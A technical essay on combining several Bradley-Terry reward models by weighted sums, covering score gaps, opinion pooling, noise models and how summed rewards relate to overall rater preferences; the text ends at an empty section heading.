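# Linear combination of Bradley-Terry rewards: its effect on preference probabilities and on interference between training objectives

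## What does a Bradley-Terry score measure?

Developers of language and image models use reward models to turn human judgments into a training signal. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers usually want a response to have several qualities, such as being helpful and harmless, so they often train a separate reward model for each quality, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results.

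Adding several Bradley-Terry scores raises two concerns. The sum may no longer behave like a Bradley-Terry score, and a model trained on the sum may improve on one quality while getting worse on another. It is easy to confuse these concerns or to mistake the first for the cause of the second. Distinguishing them requires knowing exactly what a single score measures.

### From a comparison to a score gap

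Take a rater who reads a question about a medicine and two answers to it, a and b. The rater does not grade the answers, but only picks the better one. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training language models from human feedback, gives the usual reason for asking so little: judging is far easier than writing, and people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could produce the better one. Suppose that many raters see the pair and 73 in 100 pick a. The Bradley-Terry model expresses that share as a difference between two scores, r(a) and r(b):

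P(raters prefer a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the score gap. The sigmoid function σ turns any real number into a probability. Its inverse, the logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), and turns a probability back into a score gap.

| Score gap between a and b | Share of raters who prefer a | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
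| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 99 to 1 |

Reversing the sign of the score gap gives the complementary preference probability, so a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of −1 means 27%. The same change in probability requires a larger change in the gap near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Raising the probability from 50% to 73% takes one unit of score, while raising it from 90% to 99% takes 2.4.

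Bradley and Terry wrote the model in another form. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that it wins a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The score is the logarithm of the strength, which makes the two forms equivalent. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo had introduced the same model in 1929. He had chess players in mind, while Bradley came to it from sensory testing, where a taster cannot handle many samples at once.

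Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analyzes a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4 were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Taking logarithms and setting version 1 to zero gives scores of 0, 1.57, 0.75 and 0.28. The gap of 1.57 between versions 2 and 1 implies that 83% would prefer version 2, close to the observed 80%. The gap of 0.47 between versions 3 and 4 implies that 62% would prefer version 3, although no taster compared those two.

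The model can make that prediction because it is restrictive. Four items form six pairs, and in principle each pair could have any probability, but the model has only three free scores. For n items, as Fang and colleagues count, there are n(n−1)/2 probabilities and n−1 free scores. The scores constrain the probabilities because gaps between scores add along a chain of items. If 73% prefer a to b and 73% prefer b to c, both gaps are 1, so the gap between a and c must be 2, and 88% must prefer a to c. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces one derivation of the model to this rule, which I. J. Good proposed in 1955 as a rule for multiplying odds.

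The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score and applies the sigmoid to the difference between two scores to get the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Real raters' preferences may not fit this model. For example, no set of scores can fit preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. For the taste test, Bradley compared the model with one that gives every observed pair its own free probability, and found no reason to doubt the simpler model.

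### Utility plus noise

There is also a reading of the model in terms of how a judgment comes about. Suppose that each response has a fixed utility u, and that at the moment of comparison the rater perceives this utility plus a random error e. The rater picks whichever response seems better. So a wins when

u(a) + e(a) > u(b) + e(b), that is, when e(b) − e(a) < u(a) − u(b)

Now let the errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is a sigmoid. The probability that a wins is then

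P(raters prefer a to b) = σ((u(a) − u(b))/s)

where s is the noise scale, the amount of randomness in the judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models that return a distribution instead of a single number, derives this expression from the logistic distribution and then sets s to 1, which gives the familiar formula. Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar picture in 1927 with normally distributed errors. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, so the choice of Gumbel errors is mostly a matter of convenience.

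The size of the noise can reflect disagreement between people as well as one person's inconsistency. Bradley and Terry's paper contains a small example in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The fitted gap between diet 2 and diet 1 is 2.2 for the first judge, which means a 90% probability of preferring diet 2, and −0.6 for the second, which means 36%. Pooling the two judges gives a gap of 0.5, or 63%.

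The raters disagreed, although the result looks like a mild preference. Thirty comparisons are too few to establish much about pork, but the same arithmetic applies to other pooled data. A small gap can mean either that everybody found the pair hard to judge or that people held firm and opposite views. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that rater fatigue, task instructions and differences in expertise also affect the labels.

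### Fitting a reward model

With four products one can estimate four scores directly. A language model can write a new response every time, so developers fit a function instead, a network r(x, y) that reads a prompt x and a response y. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one the rater chose. For each pair the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

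and training adjusts the network to lower the average of this quantity over all pairs. When the chosen response already leads by 2.2, the loss is 0.11. At a gap of zero it is 0.69, and when the chosen response trails by 2.2 it is 2.3. The pull on the gap is one minus the probability that the network gives to the rater's choice, so pairs that the network has in the wrong order count for most. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

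It takes a short calculation to see why this should recover the right gap. Let a share p of raters prefer a to b, and let g be the gap that the network assigns to the pair. The average loss is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

and its derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The derivative is zero exactly where σ(g) = p. With enough raters per pair and a flexible enough network, the fitted gap is therefore the logit of the share of raters who prefer a.

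But *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, points out that in practice the items in such datasets are typically unique pairs of prompt and response. For most pairs, the network therefore has no observed share to match and has to infer one from similar pairs.

If the raters are unanimous, so that p is 1, the derivative is negative at every finite gap, and the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. Bradley describes a similar effect in small taste tests, where items that always win push the estimated strengths of the others to zero. The difference between a gap of 6 and a gap of 9 may therefore depend more on the length of training than on anything about the raters.

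Raters often mark how much better one response is than another. Lambert mentions an eight-point scale in the data for early versions of Anthropic's Claude models. But he says almost everyone reduces these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before applying the Bradley-Terry loss. This discards how strongly each rater felt, so the gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistently judgments favor one of them.

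### What the comparisons leave open

More data would cure some of these troubles. Two ambiguities would remain with unlimited data and perfect fitting.

One of them is the zero point. Add a constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x, and the gap between any two of them becomes

(r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x)) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

which is the gap that was there before. Every probability and every value of the loss stays the same, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 7 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* draws the practical consequence that such scores give no trustworthy threshold for telling good responses from bad ones. A network does return definite numbers for every prompt, of course, and it may happen to order responses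 sensibly across prompts, but the comparisons did not require it to. *ResponseRank* makes the related point that scores are comparable only where training comparisons connect the items. Within a single prompt the constant does no harm, since only differences count there.

The unit of utility is also ambiguous. The preference probability depends only on the score gap, (u(a) − u(b))/s, where s is the noise scale. A utility gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives 73%, and so does a utility gap of 10 with a noise scale of 10, so comparisons alone can't determine the utility gap. They can determine the score gap, because doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, which data could refute.

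*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting models to individual users, shows the same thing for a weighted sum of rewards. Multiplying all the weights and the temperature (its term for the noise scale) by the same factor leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The paper removes this ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to one, which is a sensible convention but not a measure of how much anything matters to a user.

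In an invented example, two answers about a medicine are identical except for a glaring spelling mistake in one. Nearly every rater notices it, 99% prefer the clean answer, and the gap between the two answers' scores is 4.6. Two other answers differ in the dose they recommend, and only one dose is safe. Most raters cannot check this, 60% pick the safe answer, and the gap is 0.4. The spelling gap is more than eleven times the dose gap, but that does not mean spelling matters eleven times as much.

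A Bradley-Terry score gap measures how predictable a preference is, relative to the noise in that kind of judgment. It does not measure how important the preference is. This hardly matters for a single scorer, because a larger gap still means a more reliable preference, but it does matter when we add scores from judgments with different amounts of noise.

### One scorer per objective, and their sum

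If developers ask raters for one overall verdict, they don't need to sum separate scores, but the verdict mixes many qualities. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the features that a single reward model combines into one number. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where raters prefer a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label records which answer won, but not how much the raters valued caution or brevity. With separate questions and a scorer for each, developers can inspect each score individually and later change the balance between qualities by adjusting a weight, without collecting new labels.

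Sensory researchers had the same idea much earlier. Tasters judged attributes such as sweetness or smoothness as well as overall preference, and Bradley's chapter extends the method to several attributes per comparison. Bradley also notes that when the model failed to fit his data, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed judgments in comparisons that included those items. This is one expert's experience with food, not a result about language models, but it suggests that a single attribute can be easier to score than overall preference.

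Each quality on which raters compare responses is an objective. Given scorers r₁ to r_K for K objectives and a weight for each, the linear combination is

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

For two responses to the same prompt, the gap in R is the weighted sum of the gaps on the separate objectives. The sigmoid of the gap in R is the combined preference probability. The usual training methods need one number per response, and addition is the simplest way to get it.

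The least demanding use of R is to rank samples, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In this procedure, called best-of-N, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest R.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the scorers return R for each one, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The divergence is the average, over responses that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows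 as those probabilities diverge. Zhao warns that without such a penalty, training can reduce the model's output to a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward model. With the penalty, the size of R matters as well as how it ranks the responses, because a larger reward outweighs more of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has a known optimal solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the response and the reference model's, plus an unknown constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry loss, and the constant cancels for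 the reason given above. With several objectives, the developer can use the combined score to determine which response in a pair counts as chosen.

All of these uses treat the sum as a valid score. Suppose that answer a leads b by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 2.2 on harmlessness. With both weights at 1, the total gap is −1.2 and the combined probability that raters prefer a is 23%. With both weights at one half, the total gap is −0.6 and the probability is 35%. The two sums rank the answers the same way but give different probabilities. The definition of a score does not show which probability, if either, matches the share of raters who would prefer a when considering both qualities.

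Adding scores could cause two problems. The combined probabilities might no longer come from one score per response, with gaps that add along a chain. Or they might still have that structure, but the sigmoid of the total gap might differ from the share of raters who prefer response a overall. If neither problem occurs, a language model that becomes both more helpful and more harmful while it trains on the sum must be doing so for some other reason.

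## Is a weighted sum of Bradley-Terry scores still a Bradley-Terry model?

Yes, and the proof is short. A Bradley-Terry model needs only one score per response, and the linear combination R supplies it. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

R(a) − R(b) = w₁(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + … + w_K(r_K(a) − r_K(b))

The sigmoid of this combined gap is a Bradley-Terry probability with R as its score. It makes no difference whether the objectives agree.

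The weights can differ between prompts, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt, but the argument fails if the weights depend on which pair is being compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies a similar failure with a single objective, where raters notice some differences more readily than others. In one example with three items, A is better than B and the majority is right about every pair, but raters are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. No set of scores reproduces their choices exactly, and the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. A sum that applies the same weights to every pair cannot cause this.

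### Multiplying the odds

Adding logits is the same as multiplying odds, so the proof also has a version in odds:

combined odds of a over b = (odds on objective 1)^w₁ × … × (odds on objective K)^w_K

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly when the odds of a over b equal h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h. This h is the strength in Bradley and Terry's original form. If the odds on every objective can be written this way, so can the product of those odds, each raised to its objective's weight. The combined strength of a response is then the product of its strengths on each objective, raised to the same weights.

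Suppose that 90% of raters prefer a to b on helpfulness and 30% prefer a on harmlessness. The odds are 9 on helpfulness and 3/7 on harmlessness. If both weights are 1, the combined odds are 9 × 3/7 = 3.86, a probability of 0.79. If both weights are 1/2, the combined odds are √3.86 = 1.96, a probability of 0.66. The arithmetic mean of the two original probabilities is 0.60.

The proof is about scores, and raters may not behave as the scores imply. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the data do not fit a Bradley-Terry model, training targets the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data, averaged over the compared pairs. Zhao similarly advises reading the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. If raters judge A more harmless than B, B more harmless than C, and C more harmless than A, the harmlessness scorer is already wrong about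 some pairs. Adding its scores to others carries that error into the sum but does not break the Bradley-Terry form.

### The logarithmic opinion pool

Statisticians also use this way of combining probabilities to merge several experts' probabilities for one event into a single number. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) critiques what was already a large literature and includes an annotated bibliography. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool, which is the weighted arithmetic mean, gives 35%. The logarithmic pool, which is a weighted geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities of "hit" and "no hit" add up to one, gives 31%.

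For the two answers above, the geometric mean of 0.90 and 0.30 is 0.52, and the geometric mean of the opposite probabilities, 0.10 and 0.70, is 0.26. These add up to 0.78 rather than 1, so we divide 0.52 by 0.78 to get 0.66, which is the combined probability with weights of one half. The match is exact whenever the weights sum to one, because the logit of the logarithmic pool is the weighted sum of the experts' logits, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

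In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) defend the arithmetic mean as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence well. They recommend the logarithmic pool when all the experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. When each expert has private information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, which for a yes-or-no event amounts to giving every expert a weight of one. Suppose two climate experts each put the probability of an event at 0.9, based on different evidence. Together they have more evidence than either has alone, so their pooled probability should be above 0.9. Weights of one give odds of 9 × 9 = 81 and a probability of about 0.99, while weights of one half leave the probability at 0.9.

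These arguments do not directly tell developers how to weight helpfulness and harmlessness, because the experts all estimate the probability of the same event, while raters who compare two answers on helpfulness and then on harmlessness answer two different questions. A 90% preference on the first question need not be evidence about the second. Developers can use the algebra of the logarithmic pool, but need a separate reason to think its output matches anybody's overall preference.

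### Chains and circles

The difference between adding logits and averaging probabilities becomes clearer with a third response, c. Suppose b is preferred to c with the same probabilities as a is preferred to b, 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.30 on harmlessness. On each objective, the score gap between a and c is the sum of the a–b and b–c gaps, so the odds of a over c are 9² = 81 on helpfulness and (3/7)² = 9/49 on harmlessness.

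| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum (one half each) | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| a over c | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

For the weighted sum, the first two comparisons each have a gap of 0.675 and the third has a gap of 1.35, so the chain condition holds. For the arithmetic mean, the first two comparisons each have a probability of 0.60, so the chain condition requires a probability of 0.69 for the third, but the mean is 0.57.

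Xing proves that the chain condition is sufficient. If comparisons connect all the items, a set of scores exists if and only if the logits sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, with the sign reversed for a comparison taken backwards. If the logits on each objective sum to zero around a loop, their weighted sum does too. The logits of the averaged probabilities in the table sum to 0.52 instead.

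*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), a paper on ranking language models separately for each prompt, also averages win rates over many prompts. These averages no longer follow a simple logistic model, so the paper fits a new Bradley-Terry model to them. Such a fit can change the order of the preferences. For the three averages in the table, with each pair counting equally, it gives 0.56, 0.56 and 0.61, so a over c goes from the weakest preference to the strongest.

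The chain condition also guarantees transitivity. If a has a higher combined score than b, and b has a higher one than c, the gap between a and c is the sum of those two positive gaps, so it is larger than either. Averaged probabilities can fail even the weaker requirement that preferences not form a cycle. Suppose three objectives rank three responses in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, with a score gap of 3 between neighbors in each ranking. The average probability is 64% for a over b, for b over c and for c over a. Adding the scores instead gives all three responses the same total, so every combined probability is 50%.

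The arithmetic mean also changes how two responses compare when others are available. A Bradley-Terry model extends to a choice among several responses if each response's share is proportional to its strength. Suppose the strengths of a, b and c are in the ratio 81:9:1 on helpfulness and 9:21:49 on harmlessness. Averaging the shares gives a 50%, b 18% and c 32%. Of those who choose a or b, 73% choose a, whereas averaging the two-way probabilities gave 60%. The weighted sum gives 66% in both cases. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes this as a key property of logarithmic pooling, in which eliminating some options leaves the probability ratios among the others unchanged.

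### What the total weight does

Weights of one half and weights of one gave 0.66 and 0.79 for the same pair, although both treat the two objectives equally. To see why, write the total weight as W and each objective's share of it as v_k = w_k/W. Then

combined gap = W × (v₁ × gap on objective 1 + … + v_K × gap on objective K)

The shares determine which response has the higher combined reward. Changing W multiplies every combined gap by the same positive number, so it changes how confident the predictions are but not the ranking of responses to a prompt.

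| Weight on each of the two objectives | Total weight | Probability that raters prefer a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.94 |

The probability approaches 0.50 as W approaches zero and 1 as W grows. Xing similarly notes that attention preserves the Bradley-Terry structure when it multiplies every gap equally. In the utility-plus-noise reading, raising W changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the noise scale of the overall judgment.

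Weights that sum to one have two convenient properties. If all objectives give the same probability for a pair, the combined probability is the same. And if a developer adds the same bonus to a response's score on every objective, say for citing a source, the response's combined score rises by that bonus. With two weights of one, it would rise by twice the bonus. The second property corresponds to what Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity, which requires that new shared evidence have the same effect whether the experts take it into account before or after pooling.

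These reasons make it tidy for the weights to sum to one, but they do not show that 0.66 is more accurate than 0.79. Only data on overall judgments could show that. If 79 in 100 raters prefer a when they consider both qualities, weights of one half give too low a probability for this pair. A developer could correct that by doubling both weights, which would not change the ranking.

### Prompt constants and rules other than addition

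Comparisons determine each objective's scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and this constant can differ between objectives. Adding c₁(x) to the helpfulness scores and c₂(x) to the harmlessness scores changes the combined score of every response to prompt x by w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x). The difference between two responses' combined scores stays the same, so the combined probability is as well defined as the separate ones.

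Unlike a weighted sum, other ways of combining scores can reverse a preference when one objective's scores all shift by the same amount. A developer who wants no objective to fall too low might use the minimum of the scores, or pass each score through a sigmoid and multiply the results. Both rules give each response a single score, so they too define a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose response a scores 2 on helpfulness and −1.5 on harmlessness, while response b scores 1 and −1. Then b scores higher under both rules. A second harmlessness scorer that gives every response to this prompt 3 points more fits the comparisons equally well, but with it a scores higher under both rules.

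| Rule | With the first harmlessness scorer | With the second |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | a leads, 0.5 to 0 | a leads, 3.5 to 3 |
| Minimum | b leads, −1 to −1.5 | a leads, 1.5 to 1 |
| Product of sigmoids | b leads, 0.20 to 0.16 | a leads, 0.72 to 0.64 |

Adding a constant to one reward can change which response the minimum or the product ranks higher, and the training data do not determine that constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined reward models trained for the same quality with different random seeds. They warn that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the models have different constants. During training, they add a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the average score for each prompt towards zero. This fixes the constant, but a score of zero then represents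 the average of the responses that raters compared for that prompt, which may all have been good or all bad. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, do not have this ambiguity.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract a reference score for each prompt and objective before combining the scores with a nonlinear rule, the sum of their log-sigmoids. For harmlessness, the reference is the score of a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is an estimate of the 85th percentile among the scores of 64 sampled responses to the prompt. Any constant added to all of an objective's scores is also added to its reference score, so it cancels. When the reference is the score of an actual response, the sigmoid of the difference is the probability that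 raters prefer the response being scored to the reference response. However, the combined reward depends on the choice of reference.

Among continuous rules, only weighted sums need no such anchor. Suppose the combined gap depends only on the separate gaps, through some function G. The combined gap from c to b plus the one from b to a must equal the one from c to a, so G(d + e) = G(d) + G(e) for any two sets of separate gaps d and e. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums.

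### What the sum leaves out

A weighted sum of Bradley-Terry scores still has the form of a Bradley-Terry model, but it loses the separate preferences on each objective. If answer a scores 3 points higher than answer b on helpfulness and 3 points lower on harmlessness, about 95% of raters prefer a on helpfulness and 5% prefer it on harmlessness. With equal weights, the two answers have the same combined score R, so the probability of preferring a is 50%. The probability is also 50% when raters cannot tell the answers apart on either objective, so R alone cannot distinguish a stark trade-off from a pair of near-identical answers.

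Wang and colleagues give a less symmetric example. One response beats the reference response 90% of the time on each of two objectives. Another beats it 99% of the time on one objective but only 45% of the time on the other. The product of the odds is 81 in both cases, so an equally weighted sum ranks the two responses equally, even though the second is more likely than not to lose to the reference on one objective. This is a serious flaw if a response has to be good in every respect, but it isn't a flaw if excellence in one respect can make up for mediocrity in another. A developer can preserve the information lost in the sum by also storing the separate scores.

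For the pair with 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.30 on harmlessness, 0.66 and 0.79 both come from valid Bradley-Terry models, and 0.60 is the share of raters who would prefer a if half judged only helpfulness and the other half only harmlessness. Each number is a prediction about overall judgments, and it can be wrong only in comparison with the judgments it is supposed to predict. The target preference is the overall preference probability that the developer wants to match, and the probability distortion is the gap between the target preference and the combined probability. A claim that adding Bradley-Terry scores distorts preferences therefore has to specify the target preference.

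## When does the combined probability misstate the overall preference?

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer a to answer b on helpfulness, and 80% prefer a on harmlessness. The score gap is 1.39 on each objective. Adding the two gaps with weights of one gives 2.77, which corresponds to a combined probability of 94%. Whether 94% of raters would prefer a overall depends on how they combine the two qualities into one judgment.

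| How the overall judgment arises | Target preference | Value here | Error of the raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater adds up the qualities, then errs once | Sigmoid of the weighted sum | 0.94 | 0 |
| The rater errs on each quality, then adds up | Sigmoid of the sum, divided by the combined noise | about 0.88 | +0.06 |
| Each judgment uses one quality, drawn at random | Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | +0.14 |
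| An answer must win on every quality | Product | 0.64 | +0.30 |

The scores are the same in every row, and the probability distortion runs from nothing to 30 percentage points.

### One judge, one error

Suppose a rater weighs each quality by its importance, adds up the results, and makes a single random error when comparing the two totals. Write λ_k for the importance of objective k, Δu_k for the difference in utility on that objective, and s for the noise scale of the overall judgment. Then

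P(rater prefers a overall) = σ((λ₁Δu₁ + … + λ_KΔu_K)/s)

A scorer trained only on objective k returns the score gap Δu_k/s_k, where s_k is the noise scale of judgments on that objective. The weighted sum therefore gives the correct probability if the weight on objective k is λ_k s_k/s.

This weight combines the objective's importance with a conversion of units. If two objectives matter equally but raters are twice as noisy when judging harmlessness, harmlessness needs twice the weight. Weights of one are correct only if λ_k s_k equals s for every objective. If the overall judgment is twice as noisy as this condition requires, perhaps because raters find it hard to keep two qualities in mind, the correct weights are one half and the correct probability is 80%. A developer with even a modest sample of overall verdicts can estimate the weights by logistic regression of the verdicts on the separate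 score gaps.

### A separate error on each quality

Now suppose the rater misperceives helpfulness by one random amount and harmlessness by another, and adds the two noisy impressions. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so two errors of equal size make a total error √2 times as large as either. The gap of 2.77 shrinks to 2.77/√2 = 1.96, and the probability falls from 94% to 88%. With weights w_k that convert each score gap g_k into its contribution to the total, the rule is

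corrected gap = (w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K) / √(w₁² + … + w_K²)

This is an approximation, because the sum of two logistic errors is not quite logistic. An exact calculation for this pair gives 87.0% with logistic errors and 88.3% with normal ones.

The raw sum becomes more overconfident as objectives are added. With five objectives at 80% each, it gives 99.9%, while the corrected gap gives about 96%. If the errors are independent, the correct equal weight for K objectives is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two. Weights that sum to one are then underconfident, since two objectives at 80% with weights of one half give only 80%. But if a single misreading of the answer shifts both impressions by the same amount, the errors add in full, so the correct gap is 2.77/2 and the correct probability is 80%.

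None of this changes which answer ranks higher if the noise is the same for every pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) drops that condition. One of its models gives each response a mean utility μ and a variance v, and computes the probability that a is preferred to b as Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(v(a) + v(b))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The response with the higher mean is still preferred more than half the time, but equal differences in mean no longer imply equal probabilities, so the chain condition fails.

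### One quality at a time

In some settings, each rater judges by a single quality rather than adding several together. Half the raters may care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness, or each may judge by whichever quality stands out. If every judgment uses one quality drawn at random, the overall preference is a mixture, which is the arithmetic mean of the separate probabilities, weighted by how often each quality is used.

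A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier table of chains, the averages failed the chain condition when the objectives conflicted, but averages can also fail it when the objectives don't conflict. In the next example, a is at least as good as b on both objectives, and b is at least as good as c on both.

| Comparison | Gaps on the two objectives | Mean probability | Logit of the mean |
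|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 and 0 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| b over c | 0 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| a over c | 2 and 2 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

The chain condition requires a logit of 1.60 for a over c, or 83%, but the mixture has a logit of 2.00. They differ because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Applying the sigmoid to gaps of 2 and 0 and then averaging gives 69%, while averaging the gaps first gives 73%. For a over c the two gaps are equal, so the order makes no difference.

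Averaging logits and averaging probabilities can also favor different answers. Suppose three equally weighted objectives give answer a probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20. The logits are 4.60, −1.39 and −1.39, which average 0.61, so the combined probability is 65% in favor of a. The average of the probabilities is 46%, so most judgments would favor answer b.

Raising the 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weighted sum's figure from 65% to 80%, but the other figure only from 46% to about 47%. A weighted sum is most sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1, where the fitted reward gap partly reflects the length of training. The 65% should therefore be treated with caution, though this doesn't prove that 46% is the better target. If the 99% reflects a dangerous error that almost everybody recognized, a developer may well want it to outweigh two mild preferences.

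With two equally weighted objectives, the averaged logits and the averaged probabilities always favor the same response. The logits have a positive average exactly when g₁ > −g₂. Because the sigmoid is increasing, this is equivalent to σ(g₁) > σ(−g₂), or p₁ > 1 − p₂, which means the two probabilities average more than one half. With unequal weights, the two averages can favor different responses. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 with weights of ¼ and ¾ give 63% by averaged logits and 47% by averaged probabilities.

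### Winning on every quality

A developer might instead want to know how often a beats b on both qualities at once. If the two judgments are independent, the probability is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. With five qualities at 80% each, it is only 33%. These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. In the two-quality case, the probability rises to 80% if the same raters favor a on both qualities, and drops to 60% if no rater prefers b on both.

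The product, 64%, is not a Bradley-Terry probability, because the two answers' chances of winning on both qualities do not add up to one. Answer b wins on both 4% of the time, and the qualities favor different answers in the remaining 32%. The overall preference for answer a depends on how these splits are handled. If raters settle them by coin flip, a gets half of the 32% and its total is 80%, the same as the arithmetic mean. If raters abstain and the developer discards those comparisons, a wins 64 of every 68 that remain, or 94%. This equals the raw-sum probability exactly, because 0.64/0.04 is the product of the two odds. The raw sum therefore also gives the preference among raters who give a verdict only when the qualities agree, and it overstates the support for a among everyone who was asked.

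### Pooling the labels instead of the scores

Developers can avoid adding scores by combining the labels for all objectives into one dataset and fitting a single reward model. Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations can be used this way. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in about half of its comparisons, and the more harmless one in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the instruction that raters followed a "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model.

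The pooled labels follow a mixture, which one score per response generally cannot fit exactly. At the best fit, the predicted and observed win rates agree for each response on average over its opponents, though not for each opponent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves this and shows that a response with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher fitted score. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero shows that the average of P(y beats z) over opponents z equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)), which rises with r(y). Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a separately adjustable score for every response, and pairs whose members are drawn independently from one distribution.

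The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by summed scores even with two equally weighted objectives. Suppose response a scores 5 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, b scores 2 on both, and c scores 0 on both, for totals of 5, 4 and 0. Half of the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and all three pairs are equally common.

| Comparison | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | Pooled labels | Fitted model |
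|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 95% | 12% | 54% | 48% |
| a over c | 99% | 50% | 75% | 81% |
| b over c | 88% | 88% | 88% | 82% |

A developer who trained two scorers on these labels and added their scores would rank a first, and 54% of the pooled labels also favor a over b. But the fitted model ranks b first, because b wins 67% of its comparisons on average and a wins 64%.

The result also depends on which responses the developer sampled for comparison. If c is only a tenth as common as a or b, most comparisons pit a against b, and the fitted model puts a ahead with 53%, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Language models make this worse, as Halpern and colleagues explain, because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as another opponent. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones, but it requires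 a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure affects the scores.

According to the same survey, many prominent deployments keep only the majority's choice for each pair. The fit then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which puts response a first in the example. It also treats a 54% majority the same as an 88% majority.

### What hidden context does to a reward model

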